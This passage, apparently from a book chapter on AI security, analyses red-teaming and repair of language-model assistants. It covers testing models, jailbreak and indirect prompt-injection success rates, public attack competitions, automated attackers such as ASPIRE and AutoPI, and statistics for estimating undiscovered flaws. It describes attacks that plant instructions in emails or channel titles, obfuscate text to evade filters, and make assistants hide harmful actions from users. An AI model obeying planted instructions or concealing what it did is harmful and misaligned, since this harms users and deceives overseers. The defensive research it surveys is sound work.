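Vassilev's theorem concerns a fixed set of guardrails, but Microsoft and OpenAI keep changing theirs. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) asked in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* when repeated testing and repair would be enough.

Their model starts with a set *X* of *N* attacks. An attack can include its wording and also context such as the earlier conversation, the retrieved documents and the available tools. Testing proceeds in rounds. At the start of round *t*, the covered set *D*ₜ holds the attacks that the current defence stops, and the rest of *X* is still open.

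The model has three conditions. In every round, each open attack has a probability of at least ε > 0 of being found, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Before the next round begins, the defender truly repairs every attack that was found. Repairs also last, so an attack that enters the covered set never leaves it.

Consider a single open attack. It survives a round only if nobody finds it, which has a probability of at most 1 − ε. It cannot reopen after a repair, so the probability that it is still open after *t* rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The work is unfinished if at least one of the *N* attacks is open, and the probability of that is no more than the sum of the *N* separate probabilities:

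P(unfinished after *t* rounds) ≤ *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as *t* grows, so the defender finishes eventually with probability 1.

How long this takes is another matter. Suppose there are 10,000 attacks, each open one has a 1% chance of being found per round, and the company wants to be 95% sure that it has finished. It needs *N*(1 − ε)ᵗ to be at most 0.05. Because 1 − ε is never more than *e*^(−ε), it is enough to have

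*t* ≥ ln(*N* / 0.05) / ε = ln(200,000) / 0.01 ≈ 1,221 rounds.

Working with the exact power instead of the approximation gives 1,215. The table shows what happens when the numbers change.

| Attacks in the set | Chance of finding each open attack per round | Rounds for 95% confidence | Time at one round a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | about 1,221 | 3.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | about 1,682 | 4.6 years |
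| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 122,000 | 334 years |

If there were a hundred times as many attacks, the time would increase by little more than a third, because it depends on *N* only through its logarithm. Making the attacks a hundred times harder to find would multiply the time by a hundred. The company would therefore gain more from making its tests reach neglected places than from worrying about how many attacks exist.

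These figures assume that each patch closes only the attack that someone found. Majumdar and Chavan also consider patches that close a group of related attacks. In their example, testers draw one attack at random from the full set in each round. If every patch closes a single attack, the expected number of rounds is *N*(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*), or about 97,900 for 10,000 attacks. If the attacks fall into 100 equal groups and each patch closes a group, the same formula with 100 in place of *N* gives about 519 rounds. This reduction is the mathematical reason to repair a whole class of flaws rather than only the reported instance.

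### When new attacks keep appearing

A new feature or a longer maximum prompt makes new attacks possible. Majumdar and Chavan therefore let the attack set grow without limit, while keeping it finite in any one round. Each attack *x* has its own minimum chance of discovery per round, εₓ, from the round in which it first becomes possible. After *k* further rounds, the probability that it is still open is at most (1 − εₓ)ᵏ, so with probability 1 every attack is eventually covered.

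Even if defenders eventually block every attack, there may never be a time when all attacks are blocked at once. Suppose one new attack becomes possible each day, and defenders always block the previous day's. Each attack then works for only a day, but on any given day an attacker has the one working attack they need.

The same reasoning shows that the model is consistent with Vassilev's claim that any fixed set of guardrails misses something. Every version of a defence can be incomplete while the attacks it misses change from version to version. But the two would conflict if the set of attacks were finite. If every attack in a finite set gets a lasting repair, the defence misses nothing in the set after the last repair. Majumdar and Chavan point out that such a defence cannot belong to a class in which every defence misses some attack in the set.

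### The three conditions in a real application

If testers have a blind spot, ε is zero and the guarantee of finishing no longer holds. For example, if the purchasing company's testers never put instructions in the speaker notes of a slide deck, they will not find an attack that works only there, however many rounds they run.

Testing a place less and less often can have a similar effect. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attack will still be found eventually if the chance of discovery shrinks over time, as long as the chances from all rounds add up to infinity. Suppose testing starts in round 2. If the chance in round *t* is 1/*t*, the sum is infinite and someone eventually finds the attack. If the chance is 1/*t*², the sum is finite and the attack has an even chance of never being found. A team that tests a new feature intensively at launch and then tests it less and less could leave a flaw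 in it permanently.

A second testing method can cover the first one's blind spot. Suppose 90% of rounds use automated tests, which cannot reach speaker notes, and the other 10% use human testers, who have a 5% chance of finding the attack in each round they run. The overall chance of finding it is then 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5% per round. Incident reports also count as discoveries, but they come only after harm has occurred.

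Nobody can measure ε for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the figure of 1,221 rounds shows how the quantities are related and is not a forecast of when any product will be safe.

Repairs can also fail. OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak stopped the reported attack but left ZombieAgent possible. The fix still meets the condition if each attack counts separately, but not if the company was relying on one patch to close the whole group, as in the 519-round example. A model can also respond differently to the same input, so blocking the reported attack in one retest doesn't prove that the patch works. The defender has to decide what failure rate is acceptable and gather evidence that the patch meets it.

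The model still applies if some patches fail, provided they do not damage earlier repairs. When a patch works with probability *r*, the effective chance per round falls from ε to ε*r*. If one patch in four works, roughly the average for the automated repair systems that Ma and colleagues tested, the number of rounds rises from 1,221 to about 4,900. This assumes that every flaw has at least that chance of repair on every attempt, but *r* is zero for a flaw that the developers do not know how to fix.

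It is hard to ensure that protections are retained when the model itself changes. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two automated jailbreak methods against three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests each time. The success rate fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1. Confirmed successes with the persuasion-based method rose from 33 on Fable 5 to 597 on Fable 5.1. The comparison is not entirely clean, because Franco used a different model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, but it still suggests that companies can't assume an upgrade keeps all the protection of the old version.

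Google's open Gemma models show a similar pattern. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports attack success rates of 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. Attacks that worked on one generation rarely worked on another, with transfer rates between 1.4% and 7.9%. A developer who tested a new model only with attacks that had worked on an old one would therefore have seen most of them fail, even if the new model had other weaknesses.

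Both studies tested jailbreaks, but models also vary widely in their resistance to planted instructions. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, attacks compromised GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs and the smaller GPT-5-Nano in 8.4%. Switching to a more capable model could make a company's assistant easier to attack.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend a growing collection of test cases as a partial check on retention. Every update must block all the stored attacks and allow all the harmless examples, so a system can't pass by blocking everything. The purchasing company could store each planted email that once worked alongside similar genuine supplier emails, and rerun both sets whenever its vendor changes the model. The check covers only the stored cases, so protection against other attacks could still disappear unnoticed.

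### What faster repair can do

Since some attack may always be possible, a company also has to decide how much to spend on finding flaws early and how much on repairing them quickly after an attack. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a race to find a single flaw. The defender finds it at a rate *m*, and the attacker finds it at a rate *s* that depends on the attacker's effort. The attacker finds it first with probability *s*/(*s* + *m*). After a successful attack, the defender repairs the system at a rate μ, so the compromise lasts 1/μ on average.

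The attacker knows the defender's rates before deciding how hard to search, and gains more the longer the flaw stays usable. An attack is less profitable if the defender repairs flaws quickly or is likely to find the flaw first. If the product *m*μ is large enough, the attacker does not search at all.

In one numerical example, Majumdar and Chavan compared a defender who could pay only for faster discovery with one who could also pay for faster repair. The second defender chose to spend less on discovery and more on repair. The probability of a compromise was 0.58 for both, but faster repair cut the expected time in a compromised state from 0.58 to 0.25 time units, counting cases with no compromise as zero.

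It can sometimes do both. In another example, extra spending on repair alone reduced the probability from 0.50 to 0.36, because the attacker had less to gain and searched less. Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers in both examples for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

The model also measures harm by how long a compromise lasts, which suits some attacks better than others. If instructions planted in an assistant's memory distort every later answer, removing them after a day instead of a month prevents most of the harm. But when an assistant reveals a confidential contract price to a competitor, the harm is done within seconds, and a quick repair can only prevent later leaks.

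## What red-teaming finds and what it misses

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, repeated testing closes every flaw only if testers have some chance of finding each one. Most companies try to create that chance through red-teaming. How well it works depends on where the testers look and how varied their attacks are.

### From scope to retest

Suppose the purchasing company hires a red team to attack its assistant. The two sides first agree on a scope, which sets out the accounts, documents and tools the testers may use and what they must do if they reach real data. They also write a threat model, which describes what the imagined attacker knows and controls. Here the testers may email the officer and edit one shared folder, but may not log in as an employee. They define success as something they can check, such as a changed bank account or a contract price arriving at an outside server.

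The testers then list the places where outside text enters the assistant and the actions it can take, and look for ways the text could trigger those actions. They repeat any attack that works to see how reliable it is. Their report traces the path from the planted text to the damage, which helps the developers decide whether they face a single flaw or a class of flaws. After the patch, the testers retry the original attack and also test variants and ordinary supplier emails. Testing variants matters because a patch can stop the original attack but not variants of it, as happened with OpenAI's first fix for ShadowLeak.

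The attacks may come from a fixed test set, from people or from a program. A fixed set takes little effort to run and gives every version of the assistant the same test, but it contains only attacks that someone has already added to it. People can invent new attacks, but slowly. An automated adaptive attacker uses a language model to write an attack, receive the result and try again, sometimes hundreds of times per scenario.

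Adaptive attackers succeed far more often than stock attacks against some models. When Damianakis and Psounis tested the open model Qwen3.6-35B on the AgentDojo tasks, the benchmark's stock attack succeeded in 10.4% of the scenarios and the most successful adaptive attacker in 84.1%. But automated attackers also go out of date. In *ASPIRE*, He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran two published attackers against assistants built on Gemini 3.7 Flash, and neither succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests. One of them had succeeded in about two-thirds of AgentDojo tests on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

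### Three public competitions

The public exercise closest to the purchasing company's situation is LLMail-Inject, in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025. Each participant wrote an email meant to make the assistant send a message its user had not requested (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). In two of the four levels, the assistant searched a mailbox, so the attacker's email also had to rank among the ten most relevant. In the last level, the attacker had to make the assistant leak a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defences they faced but could not see the model's answers.

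In the first phase, 362,000 of about 371,000 emails reached the model. The defences missed 180,000 of them, but only 7,200 of the missed emails made the assistant use its email tool, and about 3,000, under 1% of all submissions, got every detail right. The organisers also ran the emails that the defences had flagged, and 21,400 of them would have succeeded. Flagged emails triggered the tool 19% of the time, compared with 4% for missed emails, so the disguises that got past a defence also tended to weaken the attack.

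The organisers then strengthened the defences and invited people to try again in a second phase. Nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all the defences switched on. The organisers had changed the filters, the instructions and the clean-up of incoming text at once, so the result does not show which change helped. The second phase also left out the two levels with a mailbox search.

The security company Gray Swan held a larger competition with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants repeatedly got every model to break its rules and elicited every target behaviour. Planted text succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, against 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The two figures cover different mixes of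 scenarios, but a gap this wide suggests that testing only what users type would miss much of the danger.

In Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, all attacks used planted text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, 8,648 of which succeeded. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant did the harmful thing and its final reply hid this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because of the concealment rule, these rates understate how often the assistants did the harmful thing. Gemini did it in about 16% of attempts, but only around half of those also met the rules for its reply.

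Successes in the Arena kept rising roughly in line with attempts, but this doesn't show that many flaws remained to be found, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One participant made small changes to a single template to produce 63 successful attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A template that works so widely is a problem for the companies that make the models, but it is a single discovery.

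### Success rate and coverage

Coverage is the number of distinct kinds of attack or condition that a test has tried. ASPIRE, an automated red-teaming system from Google, shows how far coverage can differ from the success rate. Its explorer looks for harms and entry points it has not yet tried, while its exploiter repairs attacks that nearly worked and extends those that did. ASPIRE defines a unique vulnerability as a combination of harm, method and entry point for the planted text that has succeeded in at least one test.

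| Search | Tests that succeeded | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explorer only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

A company that chose its red team by success rate would pick the exploiter over the explorer and learn of fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities. Part of the gap comes from the design, because the exploiter working alone could use only the candidates from an initial survey of the assistant. A human team that keeps reusing its best attack limits itself in much the same way.

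Success rate and the number of unique vulnerabilities can also rank defences differently. He and colleagues ran ASPIRE against Spotlighting, which marks outside text; PI-Guard, a filter; and MELON, which reruns a task without the user's request to see which actions still occur. PI-Guard lowered the success rate on AgentDojo most, from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON reduced the number of unique vulnerabilities most, from 96 to 78, compared with 84 for PI-Guard and 89 for Spotlighting. The three defences cut the count by only 7% to 19%. Each count comes from a new search that could adapt to the defence, so the counts do not show which of the original vulnerabilities a defence closed, and the smaller differences may be due to chance.

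A claim of "coverage" depends on what the testers counted. ASPIRE succeeded through all 27 places where outside text could enter and 60 of the 61 tools that read it. It reached only 52 of the 90 tools that change something, and only 27 of 63 in the more complicated of its two benchmarks. The purchasing company could be told that its testers had covered every mailbox and folder and still not know whether they had reached the tool that changes bank details.

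Damianakis and Psounis's AutoPI measures variety by technique. It works from PIAtlas, their list of 34 injection techniques divided into about 130 narrower forms. For each scenario, a language model writes one attack for every form and then reworks the failures. AutoPI can also skip the list and keep refining one known attack. The table compares both versions with two rivals on Qwen3.6-35B. For the first column, every attacker had the same computing budget as the list version. The rivals' results in the second column come from longer runs.

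| Attacker | AgentDojo scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, refining one attack | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 |

The list version covered 91% of the techniques, and no other method covered more than 65%, but it broke about half as many scenarios as Climbing the Hill. More than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes used the same technique, usually combined with others. For a company, Climbing the Hill would be a better test of whether a determined attacker could get in. When deciding what to repair, the company's developers would learn more from the list version's wider set of attacks, because training a model on a narrow set can leave it open to others.

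The results are less clear on a stronger model, Claude Haiku 5.5, where the list version broke only two more scenarios than the stock attack alone. Its few successes used nine techniques, compared with seven for Climbing the Hill, which is too small a difference to rank the two.

### What the AI companies do

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all run into the problem of narrow attacks, according to Damianakis and Psounis, who cite the companies' 2026 reports. OpenAI trains an attacking model called GPT-Red by self-play, in which it and a defending model improve against each other. When OpenAI trained it against a single defender, GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI now requires that its attacker not settle into one style, and checks the variety by inspection.

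A red team can miss a weakness even when its tools can exploit it. In Google's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each, but in only 36% when Google restricted the attacker to a single technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently did not use it enough. This is why it helps to reward an attacker for finding new manipulation techniques and not merely new wordings, as Google does with the one it uses on Gemini 4.

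Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that "Fixed datasets of known attacks can provide a false sense of security". Anthropic and Google still replay a stored set of attacks from the Arena competition, which is useful for comparing successive versions of a model. But participants developed those attacks against older models such as Claude Opus 4.5, so a low score on them is weak evidence of what a new attacker could do. Google has not published its list of strategies or any coverage figures, so outsiders cannot compare its coverage with the other companies'.

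### When the list is also the yardstick

AutoPI uses PIAtlas both to build its attacks and to measure its coverage, so a high score could simply show that it followed its own instructions. Damianakis and Psounis tried to test for this by having a separate model label each successful attack in three runs. They gave the model only the attack's text, not the attacker's identity or the intended technique. They also compared equal numbers of successes from each attacker, because an attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique.

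When compared at 98 successes each, AutoPI's attacks used 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner's used 20.4, a much smaller gap than 31 to 22. Another check ignored the list of techniques and measured how far apart the attacks were in two embedding models. AutoPI's attacks were slightly more spread out in one model and PIMiner's in the other, but AutoPI led in both on the scenarios that the stock attack could not break. AutoPI probably does produce more varied attacks on AgentDojo, but the headline figures exaggerate the difference. Although AutoPI worked through the list, three techniques on it succeeded for a rival and never for AutoPI.

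These checks cannot detect what the list leaves out. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort techniques into six classes according to which part of the planted text does the work:

- the instruction itself
- its apparent source
- how readable it is to a filter
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation it describes
- the form of answer it demands

The six classes leave out, by design, how the text reaches the model and what the attacker wants. In a review of 13 real incidents, no attack needed more than three of the classes, and in many the delivery was decisive. The EchoLeak email, for example, used two of the classes, but the leak also depended on the link filter and the Teams service. A red team could cover all six classes without testing the filter or the service.

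Damianakis and Psounis also compared PIAtlas with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and found none that required a seventh class. However, they placed 709 of those categories outside the scope of PIAtlas, mostly because the categories described things like delivery or goals. This weakens the support for six classes, because a category that did not fit any of them could be ruled out of scope instead of adding a seventh.

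The list is still useful for finding gaps in other tests. Damianakis and Psounis counted a class as present in a benchmark if at least 5% of its attacks used it. By that measure, four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences, including AgentDojo, cover only two to four of the six classes. About 69% of the sampled attacks on LLMail-Inject used obfuscation, which makes text harder for a filter to read, compared with 5% in the curated collections. A defence could therefore do well on the standard benchmarks without being tested against much of what people try when they face a filter.

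### Where new classes come from

The competitions attracted many inventive people but gave them little room to find a new class of vulnerability. In the Arena, the organisers fixed where each participant's text would appear and the exact harmful action it had to cause. In LLMail-Inject, the assistant always had to send an email. A participant who noticed that a chat window could leak data through pictures could not have entered that discovery. Abdelnabi and colleagues kept the goal narrow to collect enough attacks on every combination of model and defence, which is reasonable for comparing defences.

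ASPIRE has more freedom, because it studies an assistant's tools and proposes its own harms. In one test, an assistant followed instructions in the title of an empty chat channel. The builders had assumed a title was only a label. In another, a coding assistant gave an attacker lasting access to private code. These findings are useful, but they look more like new instances of prompt injection than a new class of vulnerability. ASPIRE also starts from the tools the builders have described, so it would be unlikely to find an undocumented setting like the one behind CoSnitch.

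Blocking old attacks can push red-teamers to find new ones. For LLMail-Inject's second phase, the organisers blocked attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them. When they later ran the same text classifier on the working attacks from each phase, it caught 60% from the first and 43% from the second. The purchasing company could likewise block whatever worked in one round before starting the next.

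How testers are paid also affects what they look for. The 2025 agent competition had a prize fund of $171,800 and paid partly for the number of successes and partly for being first to break a target. Paying by number encourages people to reuse a good template, while paying for firsts gives them a reason to look elsewhere. Companies that run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for reported flaws, face the same choice. Researchers also have little reason to report a problem that a bounty's rules exclude, such as an assistant that relies on an old price list.

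Specialists in the trade can recognise harm that a security tester would miss. An experienced buyer, for example, would notice that the assistant had quoted a price without its minimum order. Bloomberg's finance taxonomy came from this kind of knowledge. The three competitions did not measure how much such specialists add, because entry was open to anyone and the organisers had already decided what counted as harm.

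Researchers working on their own initiative found the attack chains behind EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ZombieAgent. Nobody had given them a target action, so they could combine a misled model with a weakness in a browser or a trusted service. Radware also returned to ChatGPT after the first patch, in effect retesting it without a request from OpenAI. This freedom probably makes outside research the best source of new combinations, though such research rarely covers private assistants.

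Published discoveries also help catalogues grow. Damianakis and Psounis will add a class to PIAtlas only if it appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents. Competition organisers disagree about how much to release. Abdelnabi and colleagues published all the attacks. Gray Swan gave its full Arena data to the UK and US government institutes, and gave each participating AI company the attacks on its own models and on open ones. It publicly released 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on no closed model. This keeps the most effective attacks from criminals, but also from small companies that want to test their assistants.

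### Whether success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates have no sound basis. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's goals and resources and on what counts as success. Comparing two rates makes sense if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each test measures its own accurately. Red-teaming studies often make a mistake similar to judging a new medical treatment by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old treatment's three-year rate.

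The exercises in this section divide different things by different things.

| Exercise | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, first phase | Emails that passed every step | Under 1% |
| LLMail-Inject, leak level with all defences (GPT-4o-mini) | Teams that tried and eventually succeeded | 16.6% |
| 2025 agent competition, planted text | Successes per user session | 27.1% |
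| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Successes per attempt, usually with the harm concealed | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| ASPIRE on AgentDojo | Successes among the tests it designed | 52.4% |
| AutoPI's list version on AgentDojo | Scenarios broken at least once in up to 529 attempts | 42.9% |

The number of attempts alone can greatly change an attack's reported success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. An attack that works 2% of the time would then have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 tries.

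Real attempts are not independent, so the success rate per attempt does not reliably predict the share of scenarios broken. Participants in the Arena made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of 37 scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 80% of the scenarios. They broke 13, or 35%. Uneven effort may explain some of the difference, but the model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, which the average rate does not show.

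ASPIRE's comparison with older attackers has a similar problem. ASPIRE had a success rate of 52.4%, against 0.7% or less for the older attackers, but it wrote its own user requests and chose its own harms, while the older attackers had to work with the benchmark's fixed requests. The result supports searching more widely, but does not show that ASPIRE writes better attacks for the same task.

Some comparisons are more reliable. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models that could run them, which removed differences in how hard people had tried to attack each model. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of attacks succeeding, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the least. The broad order of the models was therefore more reliable than the exact ranking. More of the replayed attacks had originally succeeded against weak models than against strong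 ones, which may have affected the rates.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted each team once, as having solved a level or not, so that a team that sent thousands of emails would not dominate the result. With GPT-4o-mini on the leak level, 60% of teams eventually beat the text classifier when it was the only defence, and 16.6% beat all the defences together. Successful teams needed an average of 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. For the purchasing company, the number of attempts may be more informative than the percentage of teams that succeeded, because somebody might notice 500 strange emails from one supplier.

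### The charge of theatre

Some critics call red-teaming theatre. A company can choose the scope, the testers and the published results, then cite the exercise as evidence that its product is safe. The public has no way to tell whether the testing was thorough enough. The choice of test can also make a product look safer than it is. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that at most 0.2% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5 on several standard benchmarks for assistants, compared with 22.8% of the attacks they replayed from their competition.

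Defenders of red-teaming can reply that a successful attack proves a flaw exists, whoever paid for the test, and that the developers can then fix it. The criticism applies mainly to exercises that find little, because a low success rate can come from a strong product or a weak test. He and colleagues accept this in ASPIRE's reports, which mark combinations that failed or that nobody tested and do not treat them as safe.

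Outsiders can also limit a company's control over the result. Government institutes in the UK and US coordinated the judging of the 2025 agent competition and decided appeals. The LLMail-Inject organisers released their code and nearly all their defences, so other researchers can check the analysis. A customer of a private exercise usually gets neither safeguard, but it could at least ask its vendor which entry points and actions the testers covered, how many attempts they made, and whether they could change their attacks when they tested the patch.

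## Estimating how much testing has not found

A red team reports what it found, but the company also needs to know how much the team missed. The results give some indication. A long run of tests without a failure limits how common failures can be, and flaws that turned up only once suggest there are others nobody has seen.

### When a test finds nothing

Suppose the purchasing company's testers put 3,000 questions to the assistant and every answer is acceptable. If the assistant fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

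(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1%. A service with that failure rate and a million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day, yet would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing the test. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the testers would need three million clean trials.

Trials are often less independent than they look. If the 3,000 trials were 30 emails in 100 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, the testers would in effect have run 30 trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

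One harmless answer is also weak evidence that the next answer to the same question will be harmless, because models choose their words partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, using its most likely wording, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

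Angell and colleagues also found a way to measure such small probabilities with fewer samples. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer to correct for the change. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its model could not use it. Even innocent rewording of a question could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another.

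The 3/*n* rule works best for failures without an attacker. The company could draw a random sample of 300 questions its officers have asked and check the answers against current contracts. If all 300 were right, the rate of wrong answers would probably be below 1%, or fewer than five a day if the officers ask 500 questions a day. The count starts again when the vendor changes the model, because the earlier trials were run on the old version.

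### When a test finds flaws

Now suppose the red team has 400 successful attacks and sorts them into kinds. It saw 12 of the kinds exactly once, 6 exactly twice and the rest more often. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next successful attack will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen once, *f*₁, divided by the number of findings, *n*:

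*f*₁ / *n* = 12 / 400 = 3%

To see why, we can pick one of the 400 findings at random and imagine that it arrived last. It would have been new only if none of the other 399 were of the same kind. That is true of 12 findings, so the chance is 12 in 400, or 3%. The next finding should have about the same chance of being new.

The 3% does not show how many kinds are missing, since it could be split among a dozen uncommon kinds or thousands of very rare ones. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower bound, where *f*₂ is the number of kinds seen twice:

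*f*₁² / (2*f*₂) = 144 / 12 = 12

At least about 12 kinds of vulnerability probably remain unseen. *The Statistical Compass* (Cui, 2026) introduces the general problem through undiscovered species and the words that Shakespeare never used.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, brought these methods from ecology into software testing by treating each test input as a sampled insect and each program behaviour as a species. The ecologists' formulas can also predict what more testing would find. With the red team's numbers, another 400 successful attacks would reveal seven or eight new kinds, and the chance that the next success is of a new kind would fall from 3% to about 1.1%. Böhme checked such estimates on six open-source programs, using 8.2 months of automated testing, and found them reasonably accurate.

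Automated testers of ordinary software run millions of inputs, while a red team may have only a few hundred successes. A standard formula for sampling error gives a range of about 0.6% to 5.4% for the 3% estimate. Chao's bound is even less stable. If two of the 12 kinds seen once had turned up a second time, with total successes still at 400, the bound would have dropped from 12 unseen kinds to about 6.

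*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies this problem in very small samples. In its worked example, a model answered a question about America's oil-producing allies 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared only once, so the Good-Turing estimate for an unseen meaning was 3/15, or 20%. The researchers put the true figure at 21%, but if only two meanings had appeared once, the estimate would have been 13%.

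Chao's formula estimated the total much less accurately. It gives about two unseen meanings, whereas the researchers had modelled the missing 21% as 21 meanings with a probability of 1% each. The result is still a valid lower bound, but a company that used it as a forecast would expect about a tenth of the true number.

Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50% when the estimate depends heavily on things seen only once. In the example, the corrected estimate was 20.4%, a small improvement. Across their simulated data, the correction performed about as well as Good-Turing for this purpose, so a larger sample is still needed.

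The estimate can also be far too high when one test reveals several new things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which the hundredth run of a program enters a part that no earlier run had reached. The number of program elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 runs gives 10.21, but a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, and there are three, so the estimate is 3%.

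On real programs, a tester who used Good-Turing to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the corrected method. A red team could make the same correction by counting an attack as one new finding, not three, when its technique, entry point and tool are each being used for the first time.

### Situations with too few examples

Good-Turing concerns kinds that nobody has seen at all. A kind that testers have seen once or twice may also need more testing. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, proposed a measure that includes both. They divide everything a system may meet into states and choose a minimum number of examples, τ. The blind-spot mass is the total probability of the states with fewer than τ examples:

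*B*(τ) = sum of *P*(*x*) over all states *x* with *N*(*x*) < τ

Here *P*(*x*) is how often state *x* occurs in use and *N*(*x*) is the number of examples of it in the data. For the purchasing company, a state might be a combination of file type and topic. If 40% of officers' questions fell into combinations with fewer than five tests, the blind-spot mass at τ = 5 would be 40%.

Pal and colleagues measured about 95% at τ = 5 in two very different collections, recordings from wrist-worn motion sensors and hospital admissions. They conclude that the problem is general, but they did not study language models. The agreement between the two figures is also weak evidence, because both depend on how the researchers divided the states. For the hospital figure, they sorted only 275 admissions by detailed diagnosis codes, so most codes were bound to have few.

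The sensor figure appeared only when movements were divided most finely. A second set of sensor data had 14 activities with at least 15 recordings each, so none had fewer than five. Dividing the activities by the sensor's tilt as well gave 44 states, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose each time, although the recordings were the same.

A language model may also handle a rare file type well because that type resembles a common one, so few examples do not necessarily mean poor performance. The measure is more useful for deciding where to test next. Pal and colleagues break the total down by state, which would show the company whether most of its untested requests involve, say, scanned contracts.

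### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A test of a thousand queries can miss a behaviour that will appear among a hundred thousand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such behaviour. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in the unwanted way, even if it had not done so in the test.

They then looked at how this probability grows among the riskiest queries, for example by comparing the worst one in 100 with the worst one in 1,000 in a test of 1,000 queries. They converted each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), because among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to predict how risky the worst query would be in a much larger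 set.

In the misuse experiments, 86% of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes tried for this task, the method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is accurate enough to distinguish a yearly problem from a daily one, but not to promise a customer a particular failure rate. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer.

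OpenAI tried a more direct approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and their forecasts were generally within two to five times the rate that OpenAI measured after release.

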